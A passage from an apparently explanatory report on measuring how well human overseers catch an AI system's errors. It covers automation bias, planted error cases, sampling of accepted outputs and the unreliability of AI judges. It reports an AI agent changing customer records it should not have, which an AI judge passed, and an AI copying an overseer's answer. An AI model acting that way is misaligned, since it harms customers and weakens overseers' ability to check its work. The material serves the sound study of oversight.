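The three-rater formula estimates the overseer's edge over a coin toss at √(0.76 × 0.408 / 0.48) = 0.80, or an accuracy of 90%. The other estimates follow in the same way:

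| | Truth | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's accuracy | 84% | 90% |
| AI's accuracy | 90% | 97% |
| Blind reviewer's accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Overseer's catch rate | 30% | 90% |
| Overseer's false override rate | 10% | 10% |

As with other shared errors, the formula overrates the overseer and the AI and underrates the blind reviewer, but its worst error is in the catch rate. The overseer can catch an AI error only on the 40% of cases she decides herself, and she is right on 75% of those, so her true catch rate is 30%. Copying alone raises the correlation between her correctness and the AI's from zero to 0.49. Shi and colleagues measured correlations with Sonnet of 0.39 for blind raters and 0.62 for assisted raters.

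An organisation that has tested its AI can repair the estimate. If it knows that the AI is 90% accurate, an edge of 0.8, it can leave out the agreement rate that the copying inflated:

1. The blind reviewer's edge is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, or 80% accuracy.
2. The overseer's edge is 0.408/0.6 = 0.68, or 84%.
3. Her overrides change 12% of the answers and lower accuracy from 90% to 84%. Correct overrides must therefore be 3% of all cases and false ones 9%.
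4. Her catch rate is 3/10 = 30%, and her false override rate is 9/90 = 10%.

With 1,000 cases, the standard error of this catch rate is about 9 points. The calculation still requires the reviewer's errors to be independent of the AI's. If the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.2, it would give a catch rate of 22% instead of 30%. This 8-point error is much smaller than the formula's 60-point error, so an organisation that knows its AI's accuracy would benefit greatly from having one blind reviewer judge a random sample of cases.

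### How far people follow the AI

Nobody copies as mechanically as the overseer in that example. An experiment with knee scans shows how differently real people can behave. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each diagnosed 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The interface also displayed how reliable the AI had been on earlier scans with similar output. The published counts cover 8,000 pairs of diagnoses and give these accuracies:

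| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI got right (91%) | 88% | 99% |
| Scans the AI got wrong (9%) | 77% | 67% |
| All scans | 87% | 96% |

Seeing the AI's answer lowered the clinicians' catch rate by 10 points but cut their false override rate from 12% to under 1%. If they had copied the AI indiscriminately, they would have had to copy it on about 94% of scans to reduce false overrides that much, and their catch rate would have fallen to 5%. They must therefore have been able to tell, at least partly, when to distrust it. But when the AI was wrong, about 24% of their correct unaided diagnoses became wrong ones, and the clinicians interviewed afterwards all denied that it had misled them. Asking overseers how much they rely on the AI is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their reliance.

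Other experiments have found far lower catch rates. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the study of 27 radiologists that EDPS describes, Dratsch and colleagues built up trust with ten correct suggestions and then gave wrong ones on 12 of the next 40 mammograms. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, readers at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced readers 25% and very experienced readers 46%. The AI was simulated, and the readers had to choose among several categories, which is harder than saying whether a ligament is torn.

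Training doesn't remove the effect. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

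| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases on which both groups got sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, at 28 and 37 points. Because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, the difference between the groups combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial therefore can't show how many of the errors these physicians would have caught working alone.

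The form of the assistance also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online raters check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of a fact-checking AI's output. The comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checking AI had low confidence and was right 60% of the time.

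- Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI judged correctly and 61.5% of those it misjudged.
- Raters who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations scored 79.3% and 64.0%. The gain on the misjudged sentences was too small to be statistically significant.
- Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict scored 86% where it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong.

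Showing the AI's confidence alongside its verdict did not prevent over-reliance. On the knee scans, confidence may have helped clinicians decide when to trust the AI, but here it was low on every sentence, so it gave raters little help with that decision. The effects also changed with practice. In a later round, when raters' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate than working alone. A catch rate measured with one interface and a new team may therefore be wrong for another interface, or for the same team a few months later.

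People can also rely on an AI too little. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. These radiologists under-relied on the AI while diagnosing, although De-Arteaga and colleagues associate under-reliance mainly with forecasting and over-reliance mainly with diagnosis. The organisation therefore has to measure the AI's influence in its own setting, because there is no standard copying rate that an analyst can subtract.

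### Asking for a verdict before revealing the AI's answer

The most informative change to a log is to add a column for the overseer's verdict before she saw the AI's answer. These initial verdicts can go into the three-rater formula, and comparing them with her final verdicts shows how often she switches to the AI's answer.

In the copying example, the initial verdicts would give the correct accuracies of 75%, 90% and 80%. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 100 errors. She would initially be right on 75 of those and wrong on 225 of the AI's 900 correct answers, which makes 300 disagreements. The final log has 120 overrides, so she gave way in 180 disagreements, or 60%. The catch rate depends on which ones:

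| Where she gives way | Correct overrides kept | False overrides kept | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the AI is right | 75 | 45 | 75% |
| Equally often in both cases | 30 | 90 | 30% |
| Wherever the AI is wrong, and in 105 other cases | 0 | 120 | 0% |

The initial verdicts alone thus lower the maximum possible catch rate from 100% to 75% but don't determine the actual rate. The clinicians who read the knee scans came close to the top row. Between their two rounds, they switched to the AI's side in 97% of the disagreements where it was right and 24% of those where it was wrong. An organisation needs verified labels for some of the disagreements to tell whether its own overseers are as selective.

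Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose a similar audit for hospitals. The clinician records a diagnosis, the model answers from the same information, and evaluators compare both with a reference standard. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone errs on 80, the model alone on 60, and both on 15. The clinician would catch at most 60 of the model's 75 errors, or 80%, compared with 90.5% if the errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues would then repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because a blind comparison measures only the errors clinicians could catch, not those they do catch after seeing the model's answer.

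Committing to a verdict first might change how people decide. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before answering. The others answered first, then read the AI's analysis and critique and could revise. On written cases, the AI-first group scored 85%, while the group that answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after revising. The 3-point difference between the final scores could be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). However, the AI-first group did better on the final diagnosis and next steps by a statistically significant 8.9%, so recording a verdict first may make decisions somewhat worse.

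Having physicians answer before consulting the AI also let Everett and colleagues measure how physicians' scores changed. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12. This comparison wasn't possible for the AI-first group because there were no initial answers.

The AI also has to answer without seeing the overseer's answer. The physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them, but in only 3% when it had not. Copying by the AI inflates agreement just as copying by the overseer does. The safest arrangement is to run the AI separately and store its answer before it can see the overseer's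 verdict.

Overseers may also put little effort into a verdict they know they can change. An organisation can discourage this by randomly selecting a few cases after the overseer has entered an initial verdict, and making that verdict final.

### Withholding the AI's answer at random

An analyst can measure the AI's influence on an overseer by hiding its answer on a random share of cases, without changing how she works on the rest. Random selection gives the cases with and without a visible answer a similar mix of easy and hard ones. The AI still judges every case, so the analyst can compare how often the overseer disagrees with it when she can and can't see its answer.

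Suppose the copying overseer judges 5,000 cases and the platform hides the AI's answer on 500 of them. She disagrees with the AI on about 30% of the hidden cases and 12% of the visible ones. Seeing the answer therefore eliminates 1 − 12/30 = 60% of her disagreements, with a standard error of about 3 points. This estimate requires no verified labels. But because she judges each case only once, the comparison gives only an average effect, and it doesn't show whether the lost disagreements were mostly correct or mistaken.

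Hiding the AI's answer deprives the overseer of its help on those cases. If the effect were as large as in the knee study, she would make about nine extra errors per 100 hidden cases. An organisation can avoid most of these errors by asking for an initial verdict on the randomly chosen cases, then revealing the AI's answer before she makes her final decision. Comparing her final decisions on these cases with those on the rest would show whether the extra step changes her behaviour.

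Answers can also be withheld selectively to try to improve decisions. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studied a second model that withholds predictions likely to be poor. The knee study estimated that a similar rule would reduce misleading events by 42%, assuming that clinicians would revert to their unaided diagnoses. Such rules prevent a fair comparison between cases with and without the AI's answer, because the answers are hidden in the cases the AI is likely to get wrong. An organisation that uses one can still learn about the AI's influence by showing a small random sample of the answers that the rule would hide.

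### Assigning cases at random

Comparisons between overseers have a similar weakness when their cases differ. Suppose two reviewers both have a catch rate of 80% and a false override rate of 2%. The first works on posts where the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and overrides 5.9% of its verdicts. The second works on posts in a dialect the AI handles badly, where it is wrong 10% of the time, and overrides 9.8%. A manager who saw only the override rates might suspect the first reviewer of carelessness or the second of stubbornness.

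Overseers often see different kinds of cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, the 2021 paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues on child-maltreatment calls, notes that hotline staff on weekend or night shifts may get very different calls from their colleagues. Assigning cases at random gives every overseer the same expected AI error rate, so any lasting difference in override rates, or in error rates on a verified sample, comes from the overseers and not from their cases. Random assignment still doesn't separate the catch rate from the false override rate.

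### A tool that displayed wrong scores

An accident sometimes creates variation in the AI's answers that an organisation would hesitate to create on purpose. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each family's risk from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal from the home reached 18, staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. A fault in the live database queries made some scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had seen and done, using records up to the end of 2017.

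Staff noticed many of the underestimates. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They were worse at spotting overestimates. They investigated 66% of all calls the tool flagged for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and somewhat under 34% of the correct ones.

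These results are encouraging, but the errors were unusually easy to catch because the staff could look up the correct records that the tool had misread and had learned the job before the tool existed. They might do much worse when a tool reads the records correctly and draws the wrong conclusion. The fault also didn't occur at random, and families with underestimated scores may have had other plain signs of risk that made up for the low number. The score may therefore still have influenced staff, even though calls that should have been marked mandatory were investigated about equally often whatever score appeared. Investigations of such calls had risen from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived.

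The study of Maryland judges that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found a different pattern in how judges responded to sentencing recommendations distorted by human error. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations and discount mistakenly harsh ones. An overseer can therefore be a good check on an AI's errors in one direction and a poor one in the other.

### Outcomes that exist only after some decisions

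Later events can help settle who was right, but the overseer's decision often determines whether anyone observes those events. This is the *selective labels* problem. Hotline staff investigated some calls despite displayed scores of 11 to 15, which were too low. The county went on to provide services in more than half of these cases, which suggests that staff were right to investigate many of them. Nobody knows how many of the calls they turned away also needed services.

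The bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied are another example, because a defendant can miss court or be rearrested only after release:

| | Judge releases | Judge detains |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends release | 88%: outcome observed | 12%: outcome missing |
| Algorithm recommends detention | 54%: outcome observed | 46%: outcome missing |

When a judge releases someone the algorithm advised detaining, the decision can be checked against what that person goes on to do. Wrongly detaining someone the algorithm advised releasing leaves no evidence of error, because no one sees what the person would have done if released. Scoring judges on observed outcomes alone would therefore favour strict judges.

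Random assignment recovers part of the missing information. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each receive 100 defendants from the same pool.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 90 |
| Missed court or rearrested | 6 | 14.4 |
| Detained, outcome missing | 40 | 10 |
| Possible failures if all 100 had been released | 6 to 46 | 14.4 to 24.4 |

Random assignment made the two groups alike, so apart from sampling error, the lenient judge's narrower range also applies to the strict judge's defendants. Six of the people the strict judge released failed, so between 8.4 and 18.4 of the 40 she detained would have failed if released. At least 54% of those 40 would therefore have appeared in court without being rearrested. This could not have been learned from her records alone, which are consistent with all 40 failing.

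To get a single figure, we have to estimate what would have happened if the 10 people whom even the lenient judge detained had been released. A straight line through 6 failures at 60 releases and 14.4 at 90 gives 17.2 at 100. If the last 10 people are the riskiest, the true number is higher. Angelova and colleagues relied on this kind of extrapolation.

The approach fails when all overseers treat some type of case the same way. If every judge detains defendants on a particular charge, no outcomes exist for that charge, and adding more judges or more years of data won't help. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that this is most likely where experts feel most certain. An organisation that wants to check such decisions has to deliberately reverse a few of them where that is safe, or have someone else review them.

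## Deciding which cases to verify

An organisation can verify only a limited number of cases, so it has to choose which ones. The AI errors that the overseer missed are among the outputs she accepted. Verifying only her overrides would therefore find just the errors she caught, even though overrides seem the obvious place to start because they are few and each one records a disagreement.

### Why overrides are not enough

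Suppose an overseer overrides 6% of an AI's outputs, and a panel checks the overrides and finds 70% of them right. If the organisation assumes that every output she accepted was correct, it will calculate her catch rate as 100%. Any overseer with at least one correct override would get the same result, because the assumption rules out missed errors.

The remedy is a second sample, drawn at random from the accepted outputs. Let r be the override rate, v the share of overrides that were right, and m the share of accepted outputs that were wrong. Then

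AI error rate = rv + (1 − r)m

catch rate = rv / (rv + (1 − r)m)

The AI's errors are the ones she overrode plus the ones she accepted, and the catch rate is the first group's share of the total. With r = 6% and v = 70%, the correct overrides make up 4.2% of all cases. The rest depends on m:

| | m = 1% | m = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors she accepted, share of all cases | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| AI error rate | 5.1% | 7.0% |
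| Catch rate | 82% | 60% |
| Final error rate | 2.7% | 4.6% |

In both columns she lowers the error rate by 2.4 percentage points, since she corrects errors in 4.2% of cases and introduces them in 1.8%. Checking only the overrides therefore shows whether an overseer improves on the AI and by how much, but not how many of the AI's errors the overseer leaves uncorrected.

Medical researchers made the same mistake for years under the name *discrepant resolution*. They compared a new test with an imperfect standard and sent only the disagreements to a better, more expensive test. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, recommend also testing a random sample of the agreements. Their invented example has 3,000 specimens:

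| New test / standard | Specimens | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive / positive | 1,800 | 95% |
| Positive / negative | 600 | 40% |
| Negative / positive | 200 | 15% |
| Negative / negative | 400 | 15% |

Resolving all 800 disagreements and trusting the agreements, a method called discrepant resolution, gives an estimated sensitivity of 98.6% for the new test. Running the 800 confirmatory tests on 200 specimens from each row instead gives 95.6%. The difference comes mostly from the last row, where both tests missed 60 positive specimens. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* devotes an appendix to the problems with discrepant resolution.

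### How many accepted outputs to check

Telling an m of 1% from an m of 3% takes about 530 checks. The panel would expect to find 5 wrong outputs if m is 1% and 16 if it is 3%. If the organisation concludes "about 1%" after finding 9 or fewer and "about 3%" after finding 10 or more, it will be mistaken roughly 4% of the time in either case.

That is enough to choose between two values but not to measure the catch rate precisely. If the panel finds 5 wrong outputs among the 530, the 95% interval for m runs from 0.4% to 2.2%, so the catch rate could be from 67% to 92%. Checking 100 of the overrides leaves a standard error of about 1 point in the catch rate, while checking the 530 accepted outputs leaves a standard error of 6 or 7 points.

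For a fixed number of checks, the most precise estimate of the catch rate comes from checking

√( v(1 − m) / (m(1 − v)) )

accepted outputs for every override. This is about 15 when m is 1% and 9 when m is 3%. A simple random sample of all decisions would contain 94 accepted outputs for every 6 overrides, or about 16 to 1, so in this example an organisation that samples at random without thinking about it comes close to the best design. One that checks every override first may run out of money before it reaches the cases that matter most.

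### Looking where errors are likely

A random sample of accepted outputs consists almost entirely of correct ones. An organisation can need fewer labels if it divides accepted outputs into groups with different error rates, for example by the AI's stated confidence or by whether a second model flags them.

Suppose a second model objects to 10% of the accepted outputs, and 21% of these disputed outputs are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. Then m is 0.1 × 21% + 0.9 × 1% = 3%. The best sample size for each group is proportional to its share of the outputs multiplied by the standard deviation of correctness within it (*Neyman allocation*). In this example, 31% of the checks go to the disputed outputs, and the estimate needs 42% fewer labels than a simple random sample to reach the same precision.

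When estimating m, the organisation must then weight each group by its true share. Averaging all the checked outputs would exaggerate m, because the sample contains too many disputed ones. The organisation also cannot skip the undisputed group, which contains 30% of the errors despite its low error rate.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of sampling on a benchmark of 8,000 multiple-choice questions, where GPT-5.5 was 80.5% accurate. The study grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. Taking equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.6 points, because it undersampled the high-confidence groups, which contained most of the answers. Sampling in proportion to group size gave 2.5 points, and Neyman allocation with the true error rates gave 2.4. A simple random sample would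 give about 2.8, so using stated confidence lowered the error by at most about 0.4 points, while equal allocation raised it by about 1.8. The method can help even when the confidence figures are inaccurate, as long as error rates differ between the groups.

Random selection within each group is essential because it prevents *verification bias*, which arises when the chance of verifying a case depends on something related to the right answer and the analysis ignores it. In *Validation of Cervical Cancer Screening Methods in HIV Positive Women from Johannesburg*, only some women had the follow-up examination that could confirm a result. The correction for verification bias assumes that, among women with the same test results, those examined were similar to those not examined. An organisation that draws its own random sample knows that the verified and unverified cases in each group are similar,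 but it can't assume this if it relies on user complaints, because people complain about the accepted outputs that look wrong to them.

### Confirming only positive cases

Sometimes an organisation verifies only the posts that the overseer or the AI flagged. Medical screening has the same limitation, because doctors are reluctant to order a biopsy for a patient whose tests were all negative. *Comparison of the accuracy of two tests with a confirmatory procedure* (1997) notes that sensitivity and specificity can't be estimated directly from such data, but relative measures of the two tests can. If confirmation shows that the overseer caught 1,600 harmful posts and the AI caught 1,800, her sensitivity is 89% of the AI's, whatever the total number of harmful posts.

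Walter (1999), in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, considers two initial tests. Calculating each test's sensitivity requires an estimate of how many cases both missed, which can be made by assuming conditional independence. Suppose the overseer and the AI judge posts separately, and confirmation finds 1,440 harmful posts flagged by both, 360 flagged only by the AI and 160 flagged only by the overseer. The overseer caught 1,440 of the 1,800 harmful posts the AI caught, or 80%. If her chance of catching a harmful post doesn't depend on whether the AI caught it, her sensitivity is 80% overall, and both missed about 360 × 160/1,440 = 40 harmful posts. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

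The formula overestimates both raters' sensitivities if they tend to miss the same posts. Suppose both missed 120 of the 2,000 harmful posts, with the overseer's sensitivity still at 80% and the AI's at 90%. Checking the flagged posts would then find 1,520 harmful posts flagged by both, 280 flagged only by the AI and 80 only by the overseer. The formula would estimate that both missed only 15 posts and that the sensitivities were 84% and 95%. Verifying a modest random sample of the posts that neither flagged would be a better basis for the estimate than assuming that the raters' misses are independent.

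### Combining verified and unverified cases

An organisation with 500 verified labels usually also has many thousands of unverified verdicts, and a latent class model can use both with only a small change. An unverified post that a rater flagged could be harmful or harmless, so it contributes p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) to the likelihood. If verification shows that the post is harmful, only the first term remains. This *semi-supervised* fit avoids label switching and relies less on the assumed form of dependence.

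*Prediction-powered inference* avoids modelling the raters' errors at all. It averages a model's predictions over the unverified cases, then corrects that average by the mean gap between truth and prediction in the verified ones. To estimate m in the example above, treat the second model's objection as a prediction that the output is wrong. It objects to 10% of all accepted outputs. Suppose that in a random sample of 500, it happens to object to 12%, and that 17 outputs (3.4%) are truly wrong. The estimate is

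10% + (3.4% − 12%) = 1.4%

This estimate is far below the true 3%. The method is unbiased, but here it over-corrects for a sample with slightly too many disputed outputs, because most objections are false alarms. Its variance is nearly three times that of using the 500 labels alone. A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the predictions get. The best weight here is 0.2, the gap between the two groups' error rates (21% and 1%). The estimate is then 3.4% − 0.2 × (12% − 10%) = 3.0%. This gain is equivalent to saving only 12% of the labels, compared with 42% when the same objections guided which outputs to check.

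Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, compared the two approaches in a simulation. An AI judge classified 500 items ten times each, and its repeated answers to the same item were correlated. Their latent class model allows for this by giving each item its own chance of a "yes", drawn from a beta distribution, and is therefore called *beta-binomial*. The true base rate was 30%, and 50 randomly chosen items had verified labels. The table shows the typical error of the estimated base rate, in percentage points:

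| | Good judge | Weak judge | Judge worse than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity / specificity | 90% / 85% | 65% / 55% | 40% / 30% |
| Latent class model with 50 labels | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference with 50 labels | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| The 50 labels alone | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Latent class model without labels | 8.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 |
| Majority of the judge's ten answers | 6.7 | 21.5 | 32.1 |

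Adding the unverified answers to the labels nearly halved the error when the judge was good, but barely reduced it when the judge was poor. With a poor judge, plain prediction-powered inference did worse than using the labels alone. Without labels, the latent class model failed badly for both poor judges. The simulation favours the latent class model because its data came from that model. Prediction-powered inference remains valid when the model is wrong, so it is safer when the overseer and the AI share errors in ways nobody has modelled.

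Zhang and Martinez also tested real judges, seven language models with up to 32 billion parameters, on 250 answers to reasoning questions. For judges that did better than chance, verifying 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated base rate from 12 percentage points to 3. This result overstates the value of labels, because the verified items were chosen to contain nearly the same share of correct answers as the whole set. With the weakest judges, five to seven labels chosen this way brought the error down to 3 points, whereas an estimate from that many random labels alone would have a standard error of nearly 20 points. Labels did not improve the classification of individual items, because knowing the truth about one item adds little information about another on which the judge's answers are ambiguous.

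Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a similar likelihood to estimate how often an AI fails. They first compute 75% intervals for the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate from the verified cases, then fit all the data while keeping both rates inside those intervals. This restriction stops a handful of labels from leading the fit to implausible error rates. On two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot replies, it lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Applying it separately to groups of cases with different judge confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest.

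The drawback is some bias if the true rates fall outside the intervals. When failures are rare, most of this bias comes from error in the false alarm rate. If 3% of accepted outputs are wrong, a one-point error in the judge's false alarm rate biases the estimate 32 times as much as a one-point error in its sensitivity.

Choi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about AI judges. They compared using human labels to check an AI's answers directly with using them to measure a judge's error rates, then letting the judge assess every answer. On the 8,000-question benchmark, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of 56 pairings of a model with a judge, and on a second benchmark with images it never did. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers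 directly. This is compatible with Shen and colleagues' finding because the two methods use human labels differently. Choi and colleagues use them only to calibrate the judge and discard the direct evidence they provide about the AI. Shen and colleagues' likelihood uses them for both purposes, so in large samples even a bad judge doesn't make the estimate worse.

### Auditing for shared errors

The methods so far measure how an overseer performs when they can see the AI's answer. Before deployment, an organisation may also want to know whether its people and a candidate AI fail on the same cases. It can find out with a *paired-error audit*, which Amoei and colleagues propose for hospitals and which compares the diagnoses that people and the AI make separately.

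Amoei and colleagues give an example of 1,000 cases in which the clinicians' error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. By chance, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. In the audit, both are wrong on 1.5% (95% interval 0.9% to 2.5%), about twice the chance rate. Amoei and colleagues suggest setting a limit on shared errors in advance, such as 1.2 times the chance rate, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm. If the interval includes the limit, the hospital has to check more cases or restrict the model's use.

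Their audit is much better at detecting overlap than at ruling it out. A pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. These figures follow if a pair passes only when the whole interval for its rate of shared errors lies below the limit, here 0.855%. An independent pair makes about 7 shared errors in 1,000 cases on average, but it can pass only with 2 or fewer.

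Few hospitals can adjudicate 20,000 cases, but they may not need to, because the audit also directly estimates the share of the model's errors that clinicians could catch. In the example, that share is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 87%. A hospital can decide whether 70% would be acceptable without settling whether the errors are independent. The correlation of correctness in this example is only 0.1, which shows that "twice the chance rate" can sound more alarming than it is when errors are rare.

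### Planted cases

An organisation would have to verify about 2,000 cases to find 100 natural errors by an AI that is wrong 5% of the time. It can instead plant 100 cases where it knows the AI's displayed answer is wrong, and count how many the overseer overrides. If she overrides 80, her catch rate on them is 80%, with a standard error of 4 points. The system has to intercept any planted errors she accepts before they affect anyone.

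Airports have long done this with baggage screeners. *Threat image projection* inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags during routine work. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how screeners get a message when they find or miss a projected image, and when they raise an alarm although no image was projected. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback. Many airports also use the results to assess performance, though little research has tested whether the results reflect how well a screener detects real threats.

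An overseer's catch rate on planted errors will probably differ from her catch rate on the AI's real errors, because the people who build planted cases can include only the kinds of error they know about. Suppose 60% of an AI's errors are obvious and 40% involve coded slang, and the overseer catches 95% of the obvious errors and 20% of the slang. Her true catch rate is 65%, but a test with only obvious planted errors would put it at 95%. Drawing planted cases from errors she caught in the past has a similar problem, because it underrepresents the kinds she misses. Planted cases should also include errors found by randomly checking accepted outputs, in proportion to how common those errors are.

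Planting errors also makes them more frequent, so overseers are likely to miss a smaller share of them. The feedback trains airport screeners, so their scores may not apply to colleagues who never see projected images. Overseers may also recognise planted cases. At one international airport, about one in six projected images had visible artefacts, though these affected detection only slightly. A text post that reappears every few months would be easier to recognise. People may also behave differently in a test environment, as the paid testers of Claude Code may have done.

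An organisation can check its planted cases against the two-sample formula. Suppose r = 6%, v = 70% and the overseer catches 95% of planted errors. If she catches real errors at the same rate, the AI's error rate is 4.2%/0.95 = 4.4%. She would then have accepted errors in only 0.2% of all cases, and the panel should find about 1 wrong output among 530 accepted ones. If it finds 5, the planted errors were almost certainly easier to catch than the real ones. Planted errors are still useful after such a result, because a falling catch rate on the same kind of planted error can reveal declining attention even when that rate overstates how many real errors she catches.

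### When the verified labels are wrong

All of these methods treat verified labels as the truth, but the panel that supplies them can also err. Choi and colleagues give the formula for an audit with fallible human labels. Applied to accepted outputs, it is

share marked wrong = s × m + f × (1 − m)

where s is the share of wrong outputs that the adjudicators recognise and f is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly fault.

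Since nearly all accepted outputs are correct, even a small f can make the overseer's catch rate look much too low. Suppose the adjudicators recognise 90% of wrong outputs and fault 2% of correct ones (f = 2%). If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong (m = 1%), the adjudicators will mark 2.9% of all accepted outputs wrong, and most of those marks will be mistakes. They will also judge 64% of the overrides to be right, when 70% are. The catch rate will then appear to be 58% when it is 82%.

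If the organisation knows s and f, it can solve the formula for m: (2.88% − 2%)/(90% − 2%) = 1%. But it has to estimate f too, and an estimate from 500 outputs known to be correct would have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, which is large when m is only 1%. Checking more accepted outputs doesn't reduce this uncertainty. It takes less work to have a second adjudicator independently re-examine only the outputs that the first marked wrong. Among 530 accepted outputs there would be about 15 of these, and the second review should clear most of the 10 that are actually correct. Wrong outputs that the first adjudicator overlooked would remain uncounted, but here they lower the estimate of m only from 1% to 0.9%.

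Adjudicators who share the overseer's blind spots cause the opposite error. If m is 3% and they overlook the same coded slang in half of the wrong outputs, they will report 1.5%, and her catch rate will appear to be 75% instead of 60%. Having another colleague from the same team re-examine the outputs would not help.

A panel of several ordinary raters is a weak substitute for better raters. *As if sand were stone* warns that medical datasets labelled by one to three raters may be deeply flawed, giving 81% as an example of average rater accuracy. If three such raters err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time. That would be useful for many purposes, but the panel would wrongly fault nearly 10% of correct outputs, and these false alarms would outnumber the real errors among accepted outputs several times over.

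An AI adjudicator can be very consistent and still be unsuitable. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied AI agents that handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. An AI judge gave the same verdict twice on 98% of 2,160 conversations, yet it passed 92% of those that failed the benchmark's own check of the final database. In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed a customer's records when it should not have. The judge passed all 11, even with the policy document in its prompt. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have occurred with whether one did.

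People also disagreed about whether the agent had complied with the policy. Two annotators read the same policy document, judged 120 conversations, and agreed on 65% of them. One question was whether an agent complies if it makes a misstep but corrects it before the conversation ends. They decided that it does and judged the cases again. Agreement rose to 74%, but the score corrected for chance agreement was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect. They agreed much more on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, with a score of 0.69. An organisation should therefore verify each question separately, because a single "right or wrong" label would mix a fairly clear standard with a contested one.

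Some disagreements cannot be resolved. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, studied 2,676 US patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. For 62% of them, life support was withdrawn, so nobody can know whether they would have recovered. The researchers trained models using ten defensible ways of filling in the missing answers, some based on past outcomes and some on a panel of 38 experts. The models performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 20% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%. Good performance on the verifiable cases was therefore no reason to choose one of the ten methods over another.

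When adjudicators can't settle a case, an organisation can calculate the catch rate under each defensible answer. Suppose the adjudicators find 5 clearly wrong outputs among 530 accepted ones and can't agree on another 8. With v still at 70%, the overseer's catch rate is 83% if all 8 were right and 65% if all 8 were wrong, before allowing for sampling error.

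## Running the estimates as a monitor of a deployed system

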